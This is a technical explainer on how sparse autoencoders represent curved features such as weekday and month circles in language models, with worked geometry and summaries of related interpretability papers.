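The penalty therefore moves every point in a gap inward by the same amount along the midline m, rather than along the point's own radius. The reconstruction consists of n arcs of the original circle, each shifted towards the centre. Very close to a decoder direction (within 1.2 degrees for eight latents and λ = 0.1), the second latent switches off. The one-feature formula then applies, and the reconstruction's length is almost exactly 1 − λ/2. When n is large, the arcs are so short that the whole reconstruction is close to a circle of radius 1 − λ/2.

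Leaving aside a tiny correction for the points where only one latent is active, the average loss is

λ tan(π/n)/(π/n) − λ²/(4 cos²(π/n))

The table gives the values for λ = 0.1, the penalty used in the earlier circle experiment and in Michaud and colleagues' ReLU runs on spheres.

| Latents | Average sum of activations for exact reconstruction | Radius midway between directions | Mean squared error | Total loss |
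|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.654 | 0.900 | 0.0096 | 0.156 |
| 4 | 1.273 | 0.929 | 0.0049 | 0.122 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 0.946 | 0.0029 | 0.103 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.950 | 0.0025 | 0.098 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.950 | 0.0025 | 0.0975 |

Starting from four latents, tiling can lower the loss by about a fifth at most. Going from four to eight latents achieves 80 per cent of that reduction, and at 24 latents the loss is within 1 per cent of its limit. On a plot, the curve would appear to flatten somewhere in the dozens of latents, which fits what Michaud and colleagues saw.

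The error column shows that adding latents barely improves reconstruction. The SAE explains 99.5 per cent of the variance with four latents and 99.7 per cent with 24. About nine tenths of the fall in loss between the two comes from the penalty. A researcher who looked only at explained variance would have little reason to prefer the larger SAE and couldn't tell how finely it had divided the circle.

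Finer tiling also reduces the shrinkage in each active latent. With four latents, neighbours are perpendicular and each active latent loses λ/2 = 0.05, the same as in the one-feature case. With eight, each loses 0.029, because the deficit is split between two latents that point partly the same way. With 24, each loses 0.025, half the one-feature value. In the refinement test described earlier, which recalculates the activations without the penalty, the correction per latent would therefore be smaller for a finely tiled circle than for a single feature, although the penalty is the same.

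For four latents, a real encoder can reach the ideal. Let the encoder weights equal the decoder directions and set every encoder bias to −λ/2. For a point in the upper right quarter of the circle, the latents at 0 and 90 degrees have activations

ReLU(cos θ − λ/2) and ReLU(sin θ − λ/2)

and the other two are silent. The reconstruction is the point itself minus λ/2 in each coordinate. The formula for x̂ gives the same thing, because m/cos(π/4) is the vector (1, 1). When the point is so close to an axis that one of the values would be negative, the ReLU sets it to zero, which is also the best choice. By symmetry, the other quarters work in the same way.

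In an SAE with eight latents, each latent's ideal activation rises to a sharp corner at the latent's own direction and then falls. A weighted sum followed by a ReLU can't produce that corner, so the trained SAE can approach the loss of 0.103 but can't reach it.

### A TopK SAE on the same circle

A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, so the argument above does not apply to it. How it represents the circle depends mainly on k.

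With k = 1, only the latent nearest to the point is active. If the angle between them is δ, the best activation is cos δ, and the reconstruction lies on the latent's own ray. The circle collapses onto n short line segments that point away from the centre. For eight latents, each segment runs from a radius of 0.924 to a radius of 1, and the average length is

sin(π/n)/(π/n) = 0.974

As with the slightly wrong decoder direction earlier, the shortfall comes from the angle, not from a penalty, so the relative reconstruction bias γ is exactly 1.

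More latents help this SAE too, because points on the circle are then closer on average to the nearest latent's direction. The mean squared error is 0.182 with four latents, 0.050 with eight and 0.006 with 24. For large n it is about π²/(3n²), the same as the L1 SAE's excess penalty. The k = 1 SAE thus tiles the circle because doing so reduces its reconstruction error, whereas the L1 SAE does so mainly because it lowers the penalty.

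A TopK SAE that allows two active latents (k = 2) gains nothing on a single circle by learning 24 directions instead of four. Four latents at right angles reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active at a time, and there is no penalty left to lower. Many other arrangements also give zero error, so the loss doesn't favor four directions over 24 either.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term shattering for tilings in which different points activate nearly separate sets of latents. The TopK SAE with k = 1 is the extreme case, because no two latents are active together. In the L1 SAE, neighbouring arcs overlap. With eight latents and λ = 0.1, for example, the directions are 45 degrees apart but each ideal arc is about 88 degrees long. As a point moves around the circle, one latent fades out while the next fades in.

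The same researchers looked for such regions in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Using SAEs trained on the model, they sampled points in the three-dimensional space around the days of the week and coloured each point by its most active latent. Individual latents were selective for individual days. In the TopK SAE, the regions were separated mainly by angle, while in the L1 SAE the boundaries were closer to straight cuts. The toy case may explain this difference, because choosing the nearest direction divides the plane into wedges that meet at the origin, while an encoder bias switches a latent on at a straight line that misses the origin. The comparison is only qualitative, since the real SAEs had thousands of latents and k of at least 64.

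### Directions without a preferred position

The calculation determines the angle between neighbouring directions but not where the first one lies. Rotating all decoder directions and encoder weights by the same angle leaves the loss unchanged, because an evenly filled circle looks the same after any rotation. For example, four latents at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees have the same loss as four at 20, 110, 200 and 290. The arrangement an SAE learns depends on its random starting weights and the order of its training data.

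Suppose the circle stood for the time of day, with every hour equally common, and an SAE covered it with eight latents, each firing for almost six hours. In one training run, a latent might fire from 9 in the evening until nearly 3 in the morning, and a researcher looking at the examples might label it "late night". In another run, the closest latent might fire from 10.30 until about 4.20. A label could describe either latent accurately, but nothing in the data begins or ends at any of these times. The boundaries depend on the number of latents and the random starting point of training.

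*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* draws the same conclusion from its SAE with ten latents, which had no natural set of directions to find. Chris Olah makes a more general version of the point in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), describing a feature manifold as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none of which is special. He leaves open whether some manifolds have a particularly natural set of axes.

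The data determine which plane contains the circle, though the latents' directions within that plane are arbitrary. A circle can therefore be recovered from a group of latents even when the individual latents mean little. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* tested this with two circles in perpendicular planes in a ten-dimensional space. Each data point came from either circle with equal probability. In an SAE with 64 latents, each active latent's decoder direction lay almost exactly in one of the two planes. Grouping the latents by the angles between their decoder directions, then reconstructing the data from one group at a time, recovered the two circles almost perfectly.

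They then applied the method to language models, sorting about 25,000 latents from an SAE on GPT-2 into 1,000 groups. They inspected roughly half of the groups and found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. For Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 groups and found the days and the months again, but no other clear cases. The toy method therefore works on real models, but it found few circles. It is unclear whether circles are rare or the grouping misses most of them.

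### Do latents in language models rotate between runs?

If SAEs on language models also tile manifolds from arbitrary starting points, two runs on the same data should learn different individual latents that span the same space. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the known instability of SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues provide the most direct evidence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 TopK SAEs, identical except for the random seed, on one layer of GPT-2, and counted two latents from different runs as the same if the cosine of their decoder directions was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

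The directions of the latents that rarely reappeared occupied a space with fewer effective dimensions than those of the stable latents (about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, against 80 per cent), and this space was similar from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues also built synthetic data whose true features lay in a low-dimensional space. The SAEs recovered that space, but their individual latents did not line up with the true features.

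We would expect this pattern from rotation, but a circle can't be the whole explanation. Suppose two runs each place four evenly spaced latents on the same circle, turned by a random angle. Each latent is then at most 45 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the other run, and the cosine of 45 degrees is 0.707, so every latent would count as stable under the test used by Gerasimov and colleagues. With eight latents, the cosine is at least 0.924 and averages 0.974. Unstable latents would appear only if an SAE had fewer than four latents on a circle, or if the shared space had more dimensions and so more room to rotate. The space Gerasimov and colleagues found has hundreds of dimensions. Their unstable latents also fired rarely and often responded to fragments of words, which don't have an obvious circular order.

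The calculation also matters for the idea that agreement between runs indicates true features. Marks and colleagues found that it broadly does on their synthetic data, but all of their true features were single directions. On a finely tiled circle, two runs always agree closely because every direction in the plane has a latent nearby. This agreement confirms that the circle is there, but it is not evidence that the individual latents correspond to anything.

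### When the arcs could be real categories

All of this assumes that the points fill the circle evenly, which the days of the week may not do. If the data consisted of seven equally spaced points, one for each day, seven latents aligned with the days could reconstruct them with activations that sum to 1 at each point. Rotating the latents by half the spacing between days would raise the sum to 1/cos(π/7) = 1.11 at every point. The loss would then depend on the rotation, and training would tend to produce one latent per day. A latent for Tuesday would match a real category and should reappear in different runs. The selectivity for single days that Bhalla and colleagues saw in Llama 3.1 8B is consistent with this.

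Real data probably lie between these extremes. Olah suggests looking at intermediate cases. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the feature is more plausibly continuous. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports such a test, with phrases like "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and takes the result as evidence that the circle in Mistral 7B is continuous. The paper also reports that "weekend" falls between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. The circle therefore has meaningful points between the seven days or twelve months, even if most of the data lie near the days and months themselves.

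The network itself may also divide a continuous quantity into pieces. Image-recognition networks represent the orientation of curves with about ten neurons, each responding to a range of angles, although two numbers, the sine and cosine of the angle, would be enough. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Chris Olah and Josh Batson studied why this might happen. They used the small ReLU network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, without an SAE. They arranged many input features around a circle, drew a random angle and strength for each data point, and activated the features near that angle. A length scale determined how far the activation spread, and therefore how precisely the network had to tell nearby angles apart.

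As they varied this scale, they saw signs of what they called emergent discretization, in which a network represents a continuum with separate units. They described the results as extremely preliminary and suspected that the effect at the smallest scale was a failure of training. If language models do something similar, the arcs of an SAE could reflect divisions that the model itself makes. Training several SAEs with different seeds and numbers of latents would help to test this, because the boundaries between arcs should stay in place across runs if they belong to the model, but move if the circle is evenly filled.

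## How do the encoder and the spread of the data change the result?

All points on the unit circle are equally far from the centre, so only their angle varies. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance vary as well, their SAEs stopped tiling.

### Hollow spheres and thick shells

Michaud and colleagues first extended the circle experiment to hollow spheres of radius 1 in spaces of several dimensions, with all points on the surface. They trained ReLU SAEs with λ = 0.1 for 12,000 steps, with 2,048 points per step. As on the circle, the loss fell as the number of latents grew, but it kept falling up to much larger numbers of latents, and in the higher dimensions it was still falling at 10,000. For dimensions 6 to 8, the loss between 100 and 10,000 latents was roughly proportional to n^−0.05, where n is the number of latents. At that rate, using a hundred times as many latents lowers the loss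 by about a fifth.

The calculation for the circle suggests why the fall lasts longer in higher dimensions. Two latents per dimension, one for each direction along every axis, can reconstruct any point exactly. Their activations sum to 1.273 on average on a circle and 2.33 in eight dimensions. The lower limit is 1 in both cases, so finer tiling can reduce the sum by more in eight dimensions. It also needs far more latents to do so, because halving the angle between neighbouring directions takes twice as many latents on a circle but about 128 times as many in eight dimensions.

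Michaud and colleagues then drew points whose distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, which fill a thick shell. The loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, or about 16 in eight dimensions, whereas the SAEs on the hollow spheres could use thousands. The researchers think the SAEs probably learned a basis, with two latents per axis. JumpReLU SAEs behaved the same way on both kinds of data. Michaud and colleagues consider the shell more realistic, because features in real networks vary in intensity.

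### Why a varying distance stops the tiling

They do not explain why training settles on a basis. The explanation below is an inference from the form of the encoder.

A ReLU latent fires wherever w · x + b is positive, where w is the latent's encoder weights and b its bias. This region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a plane. On a hollow sphere, the plane cuts off a round cap that covers a fixed range of angles. Suppose w has length 1 and b is −0.9. At radius 1, the latent fires on points within 26 degrees of its direction, because the cosine of 26 degrees is about 0.9. At radius 2 it fires on points within 63 degrees, and at radius 0.5 it never fires. The latent therefore can't select the same range of angles at every radius in the shell.

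The activation strength is also wrong. The latent needs weights and a bias ten times larger to have an activation of 1 at the centre of its cap on the unit sphere, since 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1. At radius 2, its activation is then 10 × (2 − 0.9) = 11, when it should be 2. A JumpReLU latent avoids this error because it outputs the full value above its threshold. But it also fires on a half-space, so the range of angles at which it fires still changes with the radius, which would explain why the two designs behave alike.

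Only a latent with zero bias is active over the same angles at every radius, and it is active on everything within 90 degrees of its direction. Adding more directions brings no benefit with such latents. For example, eight of them spaced 45 degrees apart in the plane, each with encoder weights equal to half its decoder direction, reconstruct every point exactly. But about half of them are active on each point, and at radius 1 their activations sum to 1.273 on average, the same as with four latents.

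This holds for any number of latents and any number of dimensions D, as long as the points are spread evenly over all directions and the reconstruction is exact. Let latent j have encoder weights w_j and a decoder direction d_j of length 1. Because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, subtracting the reconstruction of −x from that of x gives

Σ (w_j · x) d_j = 2x

For this to be true of every x, the dot products w_j · d_j must sum to 2D, so the lengths of the encoder weights must sum to at least 2D. Because a latent's average activation is proportional to the length of its weights, the total penalty also has a minimum. Two latents per dimension already reach that minimum, so the loss should level off where Michaud and colleagues saw it do so.

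The limit comes from the encoder, because the best possible code would keep improving as directions were added. For a circle of radius r, the ideal activations sum to r times their sum at radius 1, so going from four directions to eight would lower the penalty for exact reconstruction by 17 per cent at every radius. Dorrell's theory, which assumes ideal activations, predicts that every ray eventually gets its own latent, and the thick shell has as many rays as the hollow sphere.

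This argument has two gaps. Trained SAEs don't reconstruct exactly, so they could still use small biases. Training may also have missed a better solution that the encoder could have computed. A direct test would train decoder directions on the shell while an optimiser, instead of the encoder, finds the best activations for each point. Michaud and colleagues did not run this test.

By the same argument, another encoder should give a different result on the same shell. A TopK SAE without encoder biases ranks its latents by their dot products with x. Doubling x doubles all the dot products and leaves the ranking unchanged, so each latent covers the same angles at every radius. For k = 1 in the plane, the mean squared error is 0.182r² with four latents and 0.050r² with eight. This SAE should therefore go on tiling the shell, but Michaud and colleagues did not test this with a TopK SAE.

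### The amortisation gap

Sparse coding, the older method on which SAEs are modelled, solves a separate optimisation problem for every input to find the best activations for a given set of directions. An SAE instead learns one encoder during training and then needs only a single pass per input. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because it spreads the work of finding a solution over many inputs. The amortisation gap is the extra loss that arises because the encoder can't compute the best sparse code for the decoder. On the circle with an L1 penalty, an SAE with four evenly spaced latents has no gap, but one with eight does.

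O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a gap is unavoidable under superposition because a one-layer encoder can't recover the features' strengths correctly on every possible input. They assume that N features share a space of M dimensions, with M smaller than N, that up to K features are active at once, with K at least 2, and that the features are sparse enough for an ideal method to recover them.

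The proof needs only two features at a time:

1. When feature 2 is active alone, latent 1 must stay silent. Before the ReLU, feature 2's contribution to latent 1 must therefore be zero or negative.
2. When features 1 and 2 are both active, latent 1 must still show the strength of feature 1. The contributions add up, so feature 2's contribution must be exactly zero.
3. The same is true of every pair, so no feature may affect another feature's latent. That requires N independent readings, and a space of M dimensions provides only M.

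In the triangle of directions from the beginning, for example, the encoder output 0.5 for each of features 1 and 2 when both had strength 1. An optimiser would find the correct strengths, because only one combination of two non-negative strengths produces that vector. Doubling the encoder weights would fix this case, but the encoder would then output 2 for a feature active alone at strength 1.

The theorem covers the worst case and doesn't give the size of the gap on typical data. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier proofs that one-layer encoders can succeed with high probability on random sparse data if their weights start close to the right directions. They measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions and three features active at a time. To score the results, they matched latents to true features and averaged the correlations between the latents' activations and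 the features' true strengths.

- When they trained encoders directly on the true strengths, a network with one wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder.
- When they supplied the true directions and left only the activations to be found, the hidden-layer encoders scored nearly 10 per cent higher than the SAE. Optimising the activations of each input separately did best.
- When the methods had to learn both, sparse coding scored over 10 per cent higher than the rest on the strengths. Optimising each input on the directions the SAE had learned gave about the same score as the SAE itself.

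The hidden-layer encoders had a slightly larger advantage when the data had 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, with 20 active at a time. O'Neill and colleagues ran this larger test only with known strengths.

Some details of the set-up may exaggerate sparse coding's lead. In the test where the methods learned everything, they had only 1,024 training points. The strengths came from a standard normal distribution, so about half were negative. SAE activations can't be negative, while sparse coding, as the paper defines it, allows negative values. The comparison between the SAE and encoders with hidden layers is fairer in this respect, because both end in the same kind of nonlinearity.

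O'Neill and colleagues also trained three methods on GPT-2, each with 16,896 latents. One language model wrote an explanation of each latent from examples, and another instance used it to predict which new examples would activate the latent. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted activations that are correct) and recall (the share of real activations that were predicted) and has a maximum of 1. The median was 0.83 for the hidden-layer encoder and about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding, so the more powerful encoder gave more interpretable latents. Sparse coding had done best on the toy data but had no advantage here. The researchers had not optimised it for this scale, and its reconstruction error was higher than the SAE's. They tested only ReLU SAEs and left TopK and JumpReLU for later work.

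A better encoder may also fail to help if the SAE has already learned the wrong directions. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on new combinations of familiar synthetic features. Solving for the features of each input separately, using the true directions, recovered them almost perfectly. Doing the same with the SAE's directions did not work as well, because many of those directions were substantially wrong. They conclude that learning the directions is the main difficulty.

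This agrees with O'Neill and colleagues' third result, but it does not rule out the encoder as a cause. During training, the decoder learns only directions that lower the loss when combined with the activations the encoder can compute. On the thick shell, extra directions don't lower the loss, so the SAE would not learn them, and an optimiser added after training could not use them.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested real language models by using latents to classify text. Learning directions and then solving for each input's latents classified text better than TopK SAEs on all eight Gemma-2-2B datasets. On Pythia-70M, it was the only unsupervised method to beat a classifier trained on the raw activations. The true features are unknown in both models, so better classification doesn't show that the latents match them more accurately.

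### Which data suit which encoder

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, generalise the argument about half-spaces. They describe an encoder as a linear step followed by a projection, which replaces a vector with the nearest point in some allowed set. For a ReLU SAE, the set contains all vectors without negative entries, so (2.5, −0.3) becomes (2.5, 0). For a TopK SAE, the vectors in the set must also have at most k non-zero entries, so with k = 1 the vector (3, 0.2) becomes (3, 0). JumpReLU combines a ReLU with a projection onto the corners of a cube, which switches each latent on or off.

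The allowed set determines the shape of the region where a latent can fire, and therefore the kind of concept it can match. ReLU and JumpReLU latents fire on half-spaces, which suit concepts that are linearly separable, meaning a flat boundary can separate each one from all the others. TopK latents fire on wedges or pyramids that meet at the origin, which suit concepts that differ in angle. Because k is fixed, TopK also works best if every concept has the same number of dimensions.

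Hindupur and colleagues tested separability with six round clusters of points in the plane, each representing one concept. The centres were 60 degrees apart, alternating between distances 1 and 3 from the origin. They trained SAEs with 128 latents and measured how well single latents picked out a cluster. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 for an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 for an inner one.

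The geometry explains most of this. Each inner centre lies inside the triangle formed by the three outer centres, so any half-plane that contains it also contains at least one outer centre. A half-plane that faces the inner cluster includes both neighbouring outer clusters, because their centres lie 3 × cos 60° = 1.5 along that direction and the inner centre lies only 1 along it. A third of the points in the half-plane then belong to the inner cluster, which gives an F1 of 0.5. Turning the half-plane by 30 degrees could exclude one neighbour and raise the F1 to about 0.67, so the trained SAEs did somewhat worse than their encoders allow.

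TopK did only moderately well on both kinds of cluster, although all six clusters differ in angle. That is weak evidence against the theory, because the smallest k tested was 4. When k is at least 2, two latents at right angles can serve as axes for the whole plane, and Hindupur and colleagues report that TopK learned such a solution. With k = 1, each latent would have had to cover its own wedge of the plane.

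The test of dimension used five clusters of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. The six-dimensional cluster, for example, needed k = 8. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters and reached 80 per cent on nearly all of them. The test did not include BatchTopK, which lets the number of active latents vary between inputs.

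Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder) for both kinds of data. Each latent has a prototype, a point in the input space. The encoder computes the squared distance from the input to every prototype, multiplies it by a learned negative factor, and projects the results onto the set of non-negative vectors whose entries sum to 1. If the factor is −1 and the squared distances are 0.2, 0.5 and 3, the activations are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. Only latents whose prototypes are near the input activate, so a latent can fire on a small region anywhere in the space. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both inner and outer clusters.

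This result is less surprising given that SpaDE assumes clusters are separated by distance, as these were. Every point also belonged to only one cluster, and Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts. They don't claim that SpaDE is the best SAE in general. A language model's activation, by contrast, is thought to be a sum of many features, so a prototype for one feature may be far from any sum that contains it.

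Their tests on trained networks have the same limitation. They trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial grammar and used the parts of speech as concepts. SpaDE's best latents reached an F1 of 1, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and TopK needed a different k for each part of speech. They also tested SAEs with 200 latents on DINOv2, an image model, using ten classes of pictures. SpaDE had the highest F1 in every class and reached 1 in four of them. They did not test a large language model.

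### Data and encoder together

The table combines the measured and calculated results for hollow and thick data. "Ideal code" means the best possible activations under an L1 penalty.

| Distance from the centre | ReLU or JumpReLU encoder | TopK encoder, k = 1 | Ideal code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Tiles (measured) | Tiles (calculated) | Tiles (calculated) |
| Varying | Stops at about two latents per dimension (measured) | Tiles (predicted) | Tiles (calculated) |

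A toy result such as "SAEs tile curved features" therefore depends on both the data and the encoder. A ReLU SAE tiles a hollow sphere but not a thick shell. Replacing its encoder with TopK should make it tile the shell too.

This matters for language models because JumpReLU and TopK SAEs are both in common use. If a model represents a circular feature at varying strengths, the toy results predict that a JumpReLU SAE will cover it with about four latents, while a TopK SAE may use many more. Counting the latents each SAE uses for the same circle would test this prediction.

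## What happens when many curved shapes are added together?

The experiments described so far gave the SAE one curved shape at a time. A language model's activation is probably a sum of many features, some of them curved, and an SAE has to separate them before it can represent any of them. After finding circles inside real models, researchers tested whether SAEs can do this on sums of known ellipses, spheres and other shapes.

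### Circles that language models compute with

The best-known examples are the circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, which *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reported in 2024 after grouping SAE latents by direction. A pattern in a plane might be two ordinary features plotted against each other, so the researchers also defined what makes a feature two-dimensional. It must not split into independent parts, as a location splits into latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, as dog breeds do. When they ranked their 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents by how well they met both conditions, the weekdays came 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th.

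They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

For Mistral and Llama, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at the day or month token to a point on a circle. They moved that point to the position of a different day or month, set the rest of the activation to its average, and ran the rest of the model. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from the other day or month.

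The plane from the SAE latents also worked. The researchers subtracted the model's score for the new answer from its score for the original one, so a negative difference means the model scored the new answer higher. In layer 8 of Mistral, the difference was −2.01 with the SAE's plane and −2.58 with the directly fitted map. When they used the same two planes in layer 6, the difference was −2.32 with the SAE's plane but 0.03 with the fitted map.

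The points lie at different distances from the centre. A group's activations usually vary most along a direction of intensity, and the circle is wider where the intensity is higher. The researchers therefore describe the whole shape as a cone, but they do not measure how much the radius varies.

The cone changes what the thick-shell experiment implies for weekdays. On the shell, a ReLU latent could not fire on the same range of angles at every radius, because its bias is fixed. On a cone, a negative weight on the intensity can replace the bias. Suppose the intensity equals the radius r, and a latent has a weight of 1 on its own direction in the plane, a weight of −0.9 on the intensity, and no bias. The encoder's value is then r(cos δ − 0.9) for a point at an angle δ from the latent's direction. The latent fires within 26 degrees at every radius, and its activation is proportional to r. A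 ReLU or JumpReLU SAE could therefore tile the weekdays finely, even though their strength varies. The prediction of about four latents per circle should hold only where the strength does not also appear along another direction.

In April 2026, Bhalla and colleagues added evidence from Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded activations from layer 19 while varying one quantity in a fixed sentence, such as the temperature outside or a person's age. Weekdays again formed a circle, years formed a helix, and colours formed a bowl with hue running around it. When they moved activations along these shapes in small steps, the model's probabilities for words like "cold", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly.

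### Sixteen ellipses at a time

Soon after the 2024 paper, one of its researchers began working with Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann on an SAE that would find such features without any grouping afterwards. *Negative Results on Group SAEs* describes the attempt, which began with ordinary SAEs on synthetic data.

The data contained 1,600 ellipses in 200 dimensions. Each ellipse consisted of the points a cos θ + b sin θ, where a and b were random unit vectors. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular, so the ellipses were nearly circles. Each ellipse was present in a data point with probability 1/100, so about 16 were present on average, and the data point was the sum of one random point from each. The SAEs had 12,800 and 25,600 latents, 8 and 16 times the number of ellipses.

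Both SAEs found the planes of the ellipses. Their decoder directions lost less than 1 per cent of their length when projected into the plane of an ellipse, and L0 was close to the best possible, but the reconstructions recovered only about half of the variance. The larger SAE had about twice as many latents per plane as the smaller one, although four per plane would have been enough. Its extra latents divided the same ellipses more finely, as also happens when SAEs are trained on a single circle.

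Interference between ellipses can explain much of the missing variance. The write-up doesn't calculate this, but its numbers are enough for an estimate. If a latent's encoder weights equal its decoder direction, a point from the latent's own ellipse contributes at most about 1 to the latent's reading. Each of the roughly 16 other points contributes a random amount with a variance of 1/200, so together they add noise with a standard deviation of √(16/200) = 0.28. To limit false alarms to one latent in a thousand, still about 13 per input in the smaller SAE, the latent needs a threshold of about 0.87. At that threshold, even a latent that points exactly at the active point misses it about a third of the time.

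By the same estimate, finer tiling can also make a shape easier to detect in a crowded space, apart from any reduction in the L1 penalty. With four latents per plane, a point midway between two of them gives each a reading of only 0.71, well below the threshold. With eight, the nearest latent's reading is always at least 0.92 before noise.

### A penalty on groups

To stop the SAE from splitting an ellipse among many separate latents, the researchers assigned the latents to groups of two and changed the sparsity penalty. For activations f₁ and f₂ in the same group, the penalty is

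λ √(f₁² + f₂²)

and the total is the sum over all groups. In the earlier example of the point at 30 degrees on the unit circle, two perpendicular latents had activations of 0.87 and 0.5, so the L1 penalty charged for 1.37. If the two latents share a group, the new penalty charges for √(0.75 + 0.25) = 1, and it charges the same for every other point between their directions. More latents can't reduce this, so the penalty removes the L1 SAE's main reason to tile.

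In the first attempt, both latents of each group learned the same direction. This reduces the penalty even further, because two identical latents can split an activation of 1 into 0.5 and 0.5, which gives a penalty of only 0.71. The researchers added a second penalty for positive dot products within a group, and the pairs became perpendicular. Each group then stayed within the plane of one ellipse, but each plane still had several groups, a problem the researchers never solved.

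A single group of two latents probably couldn't have covered a whole ellipse, because a perpendicular pair reaches only the quarter between its two directions, as with two latents on a single circle. Covering the whole ellipse at the lowest penalty takes four such groups, one for each quarter. The decoder bias can't help, because it is the same for every input and each ellipse is absent 99 per cent of the time.

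The write-up identifies another problem, which larger groups would not fix. The penalty rewards latents for belonging together, but it does nothing to bring them together if they start in different groups. When the researcher shuffled the latents between groups and resumed training on the synthetic data, the SAE did not recover the right groups.

On layer 7 of GPT-2, the group SAE reconstructed slightly more variance than an ordinary ReLU SAE with the same sparsity. The two latents in a group often fired on the same inputs. For the months, the researcher selected the 25 most active latents from each SAE, and both sets reproduced the circle. The ordinary SAE's latents mostly fired on single months, while many of the group SAE's fired on several neighbouring months. About half of the group SAE's 25 latents had their partner among the 25. The groups had some effect, but both SAEs still spread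 the months over many latents. The researcher saw little in the group SAE that they could not have found by grouping an ordinary SAE's latents afterwards. TopK and Gated versions did no better.

### Capture and its two alternatives

Bhalla and colleagues model each activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds, out of a large collection. A feature with a single direction is the special case in which the manifold is a straight line. They ask whether an SAE has captured a manifold, meaning that a fixed set of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold spans, reconstructs every point on it. A circle spans two dimensions and a sphere three.

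If an SAE uses more latents than that, it may tile the manifold in two ways. In shattering, it divides the manifold into regions that share almost no latents. In dilution, it covers each region with several latents, and the sets for different regions overlap.

The main theorem gives conditions for capture. Suppose a manifold spans k dimensions, k of the decoder directions span the same space, and the cosine between any two decoder directions in the SAE has an absolute value below 1/(2k − 1). If the SAE reconstructs the manifold well, an ideal encoder using those k directions captures it with an error at most proportional to the SAE's own error.

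For a circle, the limit on the cosine is 1/3, so all directions must be at least 71 degrees apart. An SAE that tiles a circle with eight latents fails this condition because neighbouring directions are only 45 degrees apart. Under the theorem, capture therefore follows if the SAE has not already tiled the manifold, but the theorem does not guarantee that training will avoid tiling.

The proof also assumes an ideal encoder that, unlike an ordinary SAE, can assign negative activations, so two latents are enough for a circle. An ordinary SAE needs at least three for a circle centred on the origin. The usual solution has four at right angles, which include opposite pairs, and their cosine of −1 breaks the condition. In general, k perpendicular latents with non-negative activations recover only half the variance of a shape that is symmetric about the origin, because each latent is zero for every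 point on its negative side.

The additive model also confirms the earlier doubt that the prototypes in Hindupur and colleagues' SpaDE can represent single features in a sum. Suppose each input is the sum of one point from each of two unit circles in perpendicular planes. Prototypes near the data must then represent pairs of positions, so distinguishing eight positions on each circle takes 64 prototypes instead of 16. Bhalla and colleagues prove that such prototypes lie well away from the individual shapes. In their experiments on Llama, SpaDE explained about 62 per cent of the variance, while every ordinary SAE explained more than 84 per cent.

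### Forty-eight known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues built a controlled benchmark from eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, scaled all 48 to the same average size and placed them at random in 128 dimensions. Each point in the evaluation data summed contributions from four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and k between 3 and 25 on two million points.

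To measure capture, they selected the few latents whose directions best explained a shape's true contribution, turned off the rest, and checked how much of the contribution's variance the SAE reconstructed. For each shape, they also counted the latents that fired and measured how widely the points that activated each latent were spread over the shape.

The capture score was highest near k = 4. At lower k, unrelated shapes shared latents, which the researchers call shattering. At higher k, many latents fired on each point and lost their specificity, which is dilution. The researchers also use "shattering" for a neat partition, which is different from sharing latents between shapes, so the low-k result only weakly supports tiling in that stricter sense.

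The capture score peaks at k = 4, even though an SAE with so few active latents cannot capture all the shapes completely. The shapes span one to four dimensions each, about 2.6 on average, so reconstructing four of them exactly takes 10 or 11 active latents, and an SAE with k = 4 has only one per active shape. Bhalla and colleagues' own method for grouping latents gave the clearest groups at k between about 8 and 16, which fits this count better than the peak at k = 4 does.

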